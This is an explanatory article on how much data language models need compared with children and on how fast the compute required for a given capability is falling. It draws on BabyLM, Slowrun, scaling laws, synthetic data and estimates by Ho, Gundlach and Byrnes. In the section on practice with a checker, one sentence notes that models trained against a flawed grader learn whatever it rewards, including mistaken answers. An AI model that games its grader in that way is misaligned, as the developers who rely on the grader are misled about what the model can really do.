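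GPT-BERT won both tracks of the BabyLM Challenge in 2024, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025). It was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. The organizers used it as the baseline for 2025, and no entry trained on 100 million words beat it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner on language tasks, which learned by restoring text with varying numbers of words hidden, scored 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. With 10 million words, a model that concentrated on the hidden words it found hardest scored 58.3, just ahead of GPT-BERT's 57.3.

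Attempts to train language models more like children have mostly disappointed. Many teams ordered their training text from easy to hard, and it rarely helped. One exception first hid only nouns and verbs for the model to predict, and hid other kinds of words later. Choshen and colleagues report that no model that learned from a teacher's feedback beat the best text-only models, and that no entry using images beat the organizers' own baselines. This is only weak evidence against the view that interaction explains why children learn so quickly, because the interaction tested can be very different from a child's. The winning interactive entry in 2025 received a larger model's scores on the stories it wrote, while a parent answers a child's questions.

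The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026), one of the entries, found that mixing the languages throughout worked better than introducing them in stages. When *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) went to press, the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75% (guessing gives 50%). That paper's own model, trained only on French, scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French. In a separate contest for Chinese with 18 teams, the best score for language understanding was 60.99, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

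Language models need little data to learn grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that some small models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But the same small models scored barely above chance on everyday knowledge, and a study they cite found that such models were much worse than children at understanding what a speaker implies.

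So a large part of those trillions of tokens probably goes into factual knowledge, and a language model holds far more of it than any person. It can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Portugal in dozens of languages. If a model trained on 100,000 times as much data as a person had the combined knowledge of 1,000 different specialists, it would have used 100 times as much data per specialist. The 1,000 is only an illustration, and dividing by it assumes that the specialists' learning doesn't overlap, although they share a language and most of their schooling.

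A more direct test would be to restrict a model to what one child knows and see how much text it needs. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch on text limited to the American elementary school curriculum. The models used 88 billion tokens, about 550 times what a ten-year-old in a talkative home has heard. The aim was to control what the models knew rather than to use as little text as possible, so the true requirement could be much lower.

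Models can also learn from a prompt, with no change to their parameters. A large model shown one example of an unfamiliar notation will often use it correctly. Perhaps the long training builds a fast learner, and the fair comparison is between the trained model and an educated adult. But the ability to learn from a prompt seems to require a lot of data itself. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the parts of the network responsible for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 15 times what a child hears by age 10. In Li and colleagues' experiments, examples in the prompt improved performance on material within the curriculum but did little for anything beyond it. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, so bigger ones may do better.

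### Genes and brain size

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. Some psychologists think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects and of people as agents. Others think the brain's wiring only helps infants acquire this knowledge quickly. Either would give children a head start that counting the words they hear doesn't measure.

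The genome is 750 megabytes, which is too small to contain anything like a trained network, since a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. But it could specify the brain's layout, its learning rule and what it finds rewarding, and a good choice of these might save an enormous amount of data.

Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that prior knowledge matters, using a simple video game in which players climb ladders and avoid spikes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that nothing looked like a ladder or a spike, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to about 20. The experiment shows how much adults depend on what they already know, but it doesn't show that the knowledge came from their genes, because people learn about ladders after birth.

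In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel also asks why models need so much data for each additional skill, even after training on trillions of tokens. An educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn a new programming language. AI companies, he writes, hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill and let the model attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. He bases some of this on job advertisements, and although companies' purchases show that more data is worth paying for, models might still learn the skills with less. Still, if initial training were only catching up with evolution, we would expect models to need less data for new skills afterward.

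The effect of brain size is easier to check against the formulas. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel estimates that the largest models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Since larger networks need fewer tokens to reach the same performance, perhaps a network as large as the brain would need only as much data as a person gets.

The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues shows how much data this could save at most. For a fixed compute budget, the error is lowest when

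$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now make the network infinitely large, so that the parameter penalty disappears, and ask how much data D′ gives the same error as before. The answer is

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, so even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding parameters could save more data for a model with ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. If both exponents are 0.35, the saving would be nearly 30-fold, which is still far less than 1e5.

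On the curve that current models follow, making a network larger can't make up for training it on only 200 million tokens. With the constants that Epoch AI used, even an infinitely large network would have an excess error of about 1.95, compared with about 0.23 for Chinchilla.

This is not proof, because the formula treats the effects of size and data as separate, and that assumption may not hold for a network as large as a brain.

 

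### Learning to drive and to use a robot arm

Comparing people and models on skills outside language avoids the problem of counting words. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for that particular arm. Developers have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, but their models still can't do complex, open-ended work with the same machines.

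The person already has a lifetime of experience using hands and judging distances, and only has to learn how the controls map onto familiar movements. A fair test would give a model broad experience of the physical world and then a few hours with a new robot arm. If it did as well as the person, most of the gap in this area would come from prior experience. Robot models so far have had neither a childhood's worth of varied experience nor nearly as many connections as the brain, so we can't tell from their failures whether the cause is too little experience, too few connections, or something else.

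A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, or about 93,000 hours if all the waking hours of the previous 16 years count as relevant experience. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software. At 30 miles an hour, that is over 300 million hours, or about 3,500 times the teenager's total. Tesla doesn't train on all of that driving, but this rough ratio is within Patel's estimate of three to four orders of magnitude.

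The car's computer may be part of the explanation. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many connections. A network that small needs more data than a larger one to reach the same error, and beyond some point more data stops helping.

### Is a learning principle missing?

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from language models. The formula supports him, and so does the fact that models keep needing large amounts of new data to learn new skills. Also, if a known algorithm could take in 18 years of mixed experience and then learn to drive in 20 hours, it would be a much easier way to build a self-driving car than the methods companies have used, but nobody has managed it.

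Others think the gap mostly disappears when the comparison is fair. An adult learner has years of experience from all the senses, a brain many times larger than any model, and whatever evolution supplied. Developers have also had little reason to use less text, and methods already exist that learn more from each example by using more computing. On this view, the missing pieces are already known, but nobody has yet combined them at full scale.

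The second view explains the most extreme ratios well. A ratio of a million compares a model that has read about everything with a child who has heard about a few things, and it counts only words. The view is less able to explain how much data models need for each additional skill, or why blind people learn as fast as others from a small fraction of the sensory input. A gap of perhaps a hundred to a few thousand times seems likely to remain after correcting for these differences, though no experiment has measured it. If a large network trained only on a child's experience then learned new games or tools as quickly as a child, that would settle much of the argument.

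AI companies may not need to close the gap to automate a lot of work. As Patel notes, they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful learning can pay. For anyone without their budget it matters a great deal. A network with 100 trillion parameters that needed only an adult's 270 million tokens would take

$$6 \times 10^{14} \times 2.7\times10^{8} \approx 1.6\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

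to train, less than a third of what Gopher took. If it needed the equivalent of all the senses as well, say 100 billion tokens, the total would be 6e25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4.5. In both cases the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each, more than 8,000 times the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

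## Can extra computing make up for scarce data?

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) grows about fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only about 3%. Getting the best model from a given amount of compute means increasing the model's parameters and its training text in proportion, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. Developers who run out of new text will have to find another use for the extra compute.

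Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training. This figure allows for using some of the text more than once. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If 2024 trends continued, language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers overtrain heavily.

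The 20-to-1 rule gives a rough check on those dates. With N = D/20, the formula 6ND becomes

$$C = 0.3\,D^2$$

so a compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7e28 FLOP. That is 54 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, or a little under three years of fourfold growth. If the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, a run six times the size of Grok 4's would be enough to exhaust it.

### Training on the same text again

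The simplest way to make up for scarce data is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to four passes, or epochs, were almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes shrank quickly. Kim and colleagues studied how much further a developer could get with unlimited compute. They trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text, slightly more than a ten-year-old in a talkative home has heard, and measured how well the networks predicted web text outside the training set.

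By the 20-to-1 rule, a network trained on 200 million tokens should have only 10 million parameters. Kim and colleagues started with 300 million parameters. With ordinary settings, the predictions got worse after eight passes over the data. Larger networks didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest error they reached this way was 3.75.

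The cause is overfitting. A network with far more parameters than it needs can lower its training error by memorizing particular sentences. This doesn't help it predict new sentences and can distort its predictions.

Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so the network retains common patterns more easily than one-off details. Developers usually set weight decay at 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that 1.6 was best for the 300-million-parameter network and 3.2 for the two largest, more than 30 times the usual setting. With these values, the networks could make twice as many passes, and larger networks were consistently better. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that strong weight decay helps, cutting the penalty from overfitting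 by about 70%. But beyond a certain compute budget, more passes still do harm, and enlarging the network works better.

### Averaging several networks

Kim and colleagues got a further gain by averaging the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble. They trained each network separately, with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order. One explanation is that each network learns only some of the many useful patterns in the text, so several networks together cover more.

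To compare recipes under unlimited compute, they estimated the error that each would approach but never quite reach (its asymptote). For single networks with strong weight decay, they fitted a curve to four sizes between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

Here N is in billions. As N grows, the first term approaches zero, so an infinitely large network should reach 3.43. The same method gave 3.34 for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter networks, and an ensemble of three was already better than 3.43. They then estimated the limit for ensembles at each of the four sizes and fitted another curve to those limits, which gave 3.17 for an unlimited number of infinitely large networks.

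They estimated how many tokens the standard recipe would need to match these errors. To reach an error of 3.17, it would need 5.17 times as many, though this estimate is extrapolated from numbers that are themselves extrapolations. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much data, which is still a large gain.

The advantage may persist with more data. In tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the error of every recipe fell at nearly the same rate toward nearly the same minimum, which implies a constant ratio between the amounts of data they need to reach the same error. Frontier training sets are at least 10,000 times larger, so this is a large extrapolation. If the 5.17-fold saving did hold at that scale, and the text needed kept doubling each year, it would postpone the shortage by about 2.4 years.

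An ensemble takes a lot of computing to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, and trained one network on a mixture of that text and the original. The single network was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its improvement.

An early version of the paper also reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text did better than a model trained on 73 billion with the default settings. The networks had already been trained on general text, so this figure applies to adding a subject, not to learning language from scratch.

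### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest on the same problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the entry with the lowest error on unseen text wins. The unlimited track has almost no restrictions, though Q Labs set an initial ceiling of 64 H100s for a week. Other tracks allow one machine with eight H100s for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

On March 19, 2026, Q Labs claimed that an ensemble of networks had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens while using a tenth of the data. The networks had 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total. Halfway through training, the team began running ten of each network's 30 layers several times per token. This makes the network deeper without adding parameters, which is another way to use more compute in place of data.

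In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the figure to 12.9 in *q0*. They ran five training runs in parallel and saved a copy of the network after every two passes, for a total of 480 copies. After a warm-up, each new copy learned partly from the text and partly from the predictions of the copy before it. They then used a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average. A shorter version needed about 56 passes in total to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256. Most of the results come from a single run per setup, and the finished system has to run many copies for every token.

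The table converts some of the contest's records into data efficiency, using the errors that Mandal and colleagues list for standard models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens.

| Track and date of record (2026) | H100 hours | Error | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, April 24 | 2 | 3.332 | 4.4 |
| One hour, April 26 | 8 | 3.195 | 6.1 |
| Two hours, May 4 | 16 | 3.144 | 7.5 |
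| Unlimited, March 19 | 700 | 3.045 | 10 |
| Unlimited, April 23 | 2,200 | 3.001 | 12 |

Between the first row and the last, compute rises about 1,100-fold while data efficiency rises 2.7-fold. Adding compute alone brings smaller and smaller gains, though better methods can improve on this, as the savings from copying and averaging show.

The contest's multiples also overstate the gains because they are measured against weak standard models. Mandal and colleagues' own network, trained normally for four passes, matches a standard model trained on about 400 million tokens. So a factor of four comes from a better network and ordinary repetition, and everything else contributes a factor of about 3.2.

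### Text written by a model

A developer can also use a language model to generate more text from existing text, for instance by rewriting a web page as an encyclopedia article or a tutorial. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write 32 versions of every document in a 200-million-token collection. Adding these versions helped a small network as much as having 1.48 times as much original text would have. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the original leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

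These gains add to those from ensembles, but they depend on a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on trillions of tokens. Some of what it learned presumably reaches the small network through the rewrites, so counting only the 200 million tokens leaves out most of the human text involved. The team suspects that the benefit would remain without an outside model, but networks as small as theirs can't follow instructions well enough to do the rewriting.

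In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They trained a network on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite those tokens, and trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new network did better than the best one trained on the originals alone, so a stronger model is not strictly necessary to produce useful rewrites.

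In a separate experiment with an outside rewriter, their network did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the training compute. It did slightly worse on average, and much worse on computer code, which the rewriter had more training on.

Rewriting has its own cost. The rewriting model reads a token and writes a token, at two operations per parameter each, so the total is

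$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

where N_r is the size of the rewriter and R is the share of the training tokens that are rewrites. If both networks have the same size, a rewritten token costs two-thirds more than an original one. Some methods also train the rewriter for the task. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), preparing and running the rewriter took 19% of all compute for a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

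Developers can check a rewritten text against its original, but they may have no practical way to tell whether something new that a model writes about medicine or history is right. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) lists this difficulty and a lack of variety as basic problems with synthetic data on open-ended subjects. If developers don't filter out the errors, the next model trained on the data learns them as facts.

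### Practice with a checker

Reinforcement learning can work without human examples when something other than a person can score the attempts. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It needed no human games because the rules determine who has won.

Language models can practice in a similar way on mathematics and programming. A model proposes a problem, attempts it many times, and trains on the attempts that succeed. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, and running a program can show whether its output is right. These checks replace human-written solutions, so how much a model can practice is limited mostly by compute.

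The model also has to succeed occasionally. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If its chance is one in a million, the same number of attempts has only about a 0.1% chance, and nearly all the compute produces nothing to learn from. Developers therefore usually start with a model already trained on a lot of human text, and pick problems near the limit of what it can do.

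Most work can't be checked automatically. No program can confirm that a legal strategy was wise or that a manager handled a dispute well, and the outcome may take years to appear. A developer can pay experts to grade attempts, which runs into the same shortage of human data, or have another model grade them. A model trained against a flawed grader tends to learn whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. A stronger model makes a better grader, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use.

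Self-generated practice also doesn't make a system learn from less experience. AlphaStar played StarCraft for 10,000 human lifetimes by Cotra's count. Such practice replaces scarce human data with machine-made data that is easy to produce, but the learner may still need enormous amounts of it.

### A factor of ten against a factor of 100,000

If language models use 100,000 times as much text as people, a 13-fold saving still leaves them using about 7,700 times as much. If the fair figure is only a hundred to a few thousand, the same saving would leave them using about 8 times as much at the low end and a few hundred times as much at the high end.

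A modest reduction in error can be equivalent to a large saving in data. In Kim and colleagues' fits, the part of the error that more data could remove falls roughly as D^−0.235, where D is the amount of data. Cutting that part by a third therefore reduces the data needed fivefold. A saving of 1e5 would require cutting it by a factor of 15, and none of these methods comes close to that.

Slowrun is also a fairly direct test of what a network can learn from a child's amount of language. Its 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, well within the range that Frank estimates for a ten-year-old. After 960 passes through the data, Mandal and colleagues' system answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gives about 25%. The system learned from web pages rather than childhood conversation, and it had no senses and no one to ask, so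 the test can't show which of these differences matters. But if networks needed only more computing on top of current methods to match people, we would expect a higher score.

Researchers have worked seriously on this problem for only a short time, and the Slowrun record tripled in four months from a starting point of about four, so more gains are likely. But at the rate in the table, reaching 1e5 through compute alone would take nine more increases of about a thousandfold each. Closing the whole gap would therefore take a different way of learning.

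### What this means for small developers

Small developers usually run out of compute long before they run out of text. A year on an RTX 4090 is enough for a compute-optimal training run on about 51 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the public stock of text. Making 50 passes over a small collection would be a poor use of that card when fresh text is free. Methods that trade compute for data mainly help companies that have more compute than they have text to use it on.

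Q Labs says that a small standard model takes about 30 seconds on eight H100s to make one pass over the 100 million tokens. If a model of that size needed ten times as much text to match the March record, training would take about five minutes on the same hardware. The record itself took some 700 H100 hours, roughly a thousand times as much compute. That would cost around $1,350 at the price Q Labs gives for its baseline, about $12 for 47 minutes on eight H100s.

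Spending more money can't always shorten training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best results on repeated data can require an impractical number of training steps, which must run one after another. Ensembles are easier to spread across machines, because their members can be trained separately without exchanging updates.

The trade would also increase the computing needed to train a brain-sized network on an adult's 270 million tokens. The earlier estimate of 1.6e23 FLOP was for a single pass through the data. Training for 960 passes would take about 1.6e26 FLOP, nearly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

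Small developers do benefit where text really is scarce, as with a minority language, a company's own records or a narrow technical field. Stronger weight decay adds almost nothing to the cost of training. The one-hour Slowrun record, which by the contest's measure was equivalent to having about six times the data, would cost about $15 to reproduce. Small developers can also use an open-weight model to rewrite the text they have, if the model handles the language or subject well enough.

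## How fast is the computing needed for a given capability falling?

A developer who can't afford a training run this year may be able to get the same result for far less in a few years, because methods and training data keep improving. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, with hardware held constant. Despite the name, it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a result that took 9e24 FLOP one year takes 3e24 the next and 1e24 the year after.

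The computing needed for a given capability can fall much faster for developers who are matching something a leading company has already done, because they can copy known methods and train on the existing model's outputs. This is called catch-up progress.

### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, assuming that methods improve at a steady exponential rate. Over the whole period, the estimated reduction was about 22,000-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining and measures capability by how well a model predicts text.

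Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, reviews the later estimates. One that Ho and others published in December 2025 put the rate at sixfold, with results ranging from twofold to 50-fold across families of models. That estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Two other methods gave central estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold.

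The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. It puts catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. For a given level of benchmark performance, the paper finds each model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then draws a line through those models and takes its slope as the rate. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, the line starts high and falls steeply, which raises the estimate.

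Such lines often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. Ho gives this as an example of a result to ignore. The discussion of the MIRI estimate on the forum LessWrong raised the worry that Grok 3 had a similar effect. The estimate's author replied that the median across performance levels hardly depends on such outliers. He also expected the true rate to be higher than his estimate, because he had to leave out commercial models whose compute is not public.

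The statistical estimates have a different weakness. Ho's 2024 model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, and it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods in the data. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could change the estimated rate by nearly a factor of ten.

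Ho's own best guess is now that the computing needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that he might guess differently on another day.

### The falling price of a benchmark score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of using models rather than training them. They multiplied the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark by the lowest price available for those tokens, then estimated how fast this cost fell for a given score. Between April 2024 and late 2025, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on difficult science questions and competition mathematics. On a programming benchmark, they had so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

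Some of the fall in price came from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, the team looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the computing. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they divided the remaining fall by the fall in hardware prices. They attribute what was left, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

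This threefold rate is for inference, so it is partly a coincidence that it matches the threefold rate for training. The price of achieving a high score also fell much faster than the price of achieving a low one. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group. But running the benchmarks on each new generation of models did not get cheaper, because newer models tend to be larger and write much longer answers.

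### Changes that help more at larger scale

At 10-fold a year, six years of progress would make a model a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe because GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, don't look different enough to explain a factor of a million.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the earlier 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern network, replaced its newer features with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the network design that language models used before 2017, gives a 21.7-fold gain. When the team made all the changes at once,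 the gain was 7.9-fold. Adding estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raises the gain to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than the earlier figure.

The team found the missing gains when they compared networks of different sizes. The older design, an LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, compares each token directly with the ones before it. The team described a new method's advantage as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match the old method trained with C. For many improvements f is constant, but for the change from LSTMs to transformers it grows with C. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy error target and 29-fold at a harder one that takes more compute to reach.

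Extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, the level the team uses for 2023, the gains are

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The change to transformers contributes the factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size with Hoffmann and colleagues' more even split between parameters and tokens contributes the 3.7. Both gains grow with the size of the training run, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes together contribute 2.6. The team's total is lower than the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data may explain some of the difference.

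A few such changes can look like steady yearly progress. Suppose a company switched to transformers in 2017, invented nothing afterward, and increased its compute 4.1-fold each year, as developers of notable models did. By the team's estimates, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, even though its methods would be no better than the transformer it used in 2017.

The figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Ho points out that the largest LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, and the team extended the results to a level five orders of magnitude higher. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than tuning transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might not fall so far behind. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain even if the estimated difference in how the designs scale is 25% too large or too small.

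### Why small developers gain less than the headline rate

If 4.1-fold more compute increases the transformer's advantage by 63%, the advantage grows roughly as

$$f(C) \propto C^{0.35}$$

A developer with a ten-thousandth of the frontier's compute would then get about 1/25 of the advantage from the same change. Gundlach and Fogelson's team estimates that all algorithmic progress over a decade improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold at 1e16 FLOP. They estimate that hardware improved 32-fold over ten years, so better chips may have mattered more than better methods at that scale.

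Most developers also switched to transformers years ago, so they can't gain from that switch again. Someone who has trained small transformers on a fixed budget since 2019 has benefited only from later improvements.

Two measurements of small models since 2019 found rates well below threefold a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimated that the FLOP needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, based on records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small network to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The contest also fixes the training data and, roughly, the network's size. Some of the contestants' tricks may work only for this contest or at this size.

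The other measurement allowed the data to change. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han trained models on many combinations of training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data alone reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold over the six years, and better recipes alone reduced it 3.7-fold. Updating both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

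Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Many of the newer recipes were also designed to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and a small experiment can't show that benefit. Both points make it risky to apply their split between data and recipes to frontier models.

Small developers do better when they can use models that large ones have already trained. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps explain why catch-up progress is faster than a small developer's own progress from scratch, and open-weight models pass on some of the frontier's gains without any training. But a developer can distill only capabilities that some larger model already has.

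### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, thinks the fast estimates mix very different things. He tries to separate them in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have been worth less than 10-fold since 2018, or around 30% a year, not counting the transformer and the corrected split between parameters and tokens. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five other changes that Gundlach and Fogelson's team examined, and perhaps another 2 for tricks they left out. The upper figures multiply to about 9.

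Methods for handling long passages are a separate category. The original transformer could in principle read a passage of any length, but it needed so much memory for earlier tokens that long passages left the chips nearly idle. Later designs keep a more compact record of those tokens. Other methods adapt a model trained mostly on short passages to long ones with little extra training. Byrnes considers this progress very important, but he found no good way to quantify it.

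He then considers work that fits the software to particular hardware, such as by keeping chips busy or using fewer bits for each number. This might bring a 20-fold gain over a careless first version, and perhaps a threefold gain even after the easy improvements are gone. But these gains can't keep multiplying every year, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take less than one bit.

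Byrnes's fourth category is data, which includes expert-written examples, better filtering and distillation. He gives no overall figure, but he takes the billions of dollars that companies spend on expert data as evidence that it helps. He also thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. As frontier models improve, developers can distill them into smaller models that match earlier benchmark scores.

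Byrnes thinks the threefold rate is largely an artifact of scale because, as Gundlach and Fogelson's team argues, growing compute made an old invention look like new progress each year. He also disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that would be a gain of about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable.

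He suspects that Amodei is counting some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the chips now spend longer exchanging data, and engineers then restore it to 60%. Amodei might count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But if the company also counts the new chips in full as extra compute, that count already includes the gain.

Some of the people who replied to Byrnes pointed out that Amodei gave fourfold a year as the current rate, which doesn't imply a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Byrnes answered that Amodei had also described an occasional 10-fold gain, and that three of those multiplied by the smaller gains would still come to several thousand-fold.

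One commenter listed techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments didn't test, including a training method called Muon that may by itself halve the compute needed. Gundlach replied that the study covered only 2012 to 2023. The commenter also noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes thought better data could explain this, since Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books.

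I think the strongest objection is that Byrnes leaves out training for reasoning. He puts it in a fifth category, for changes that aren't really about efficiency.

 

But a small model with that training can match a larger one without it, so reaching a given score takes less compute. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about 10 times more compute, although they cost more to run.

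Ho largely accepts the point about scale but doesn't think it explains everything. Models improved considerably in the year before his review while training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* attributes most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress to data. But Gundlach puts the gain from data quality since GPT-2 at only 2- to 4-fold for a fixed amount of text. He thinks much of the rest came from using text better, for instance by not training on the same pages ten or more times.

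### Training GPT-2 again for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 an hour per chip, that cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later wrote nanochat, a small public program for training language models. He reports, as quoted in Willison (2026), that a model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

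Byrnes offers a rough split of the 600. Gundlach made a similar calculation for an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024.

| Source of the fall in cost | Byrnes, $43,000 to $73 | Gundlach, $50,000 to $672 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 10 to 11 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | about 2.25 |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | } about 3 for both |
| Data | 8 | } |
| Total | 600 | about 74 |

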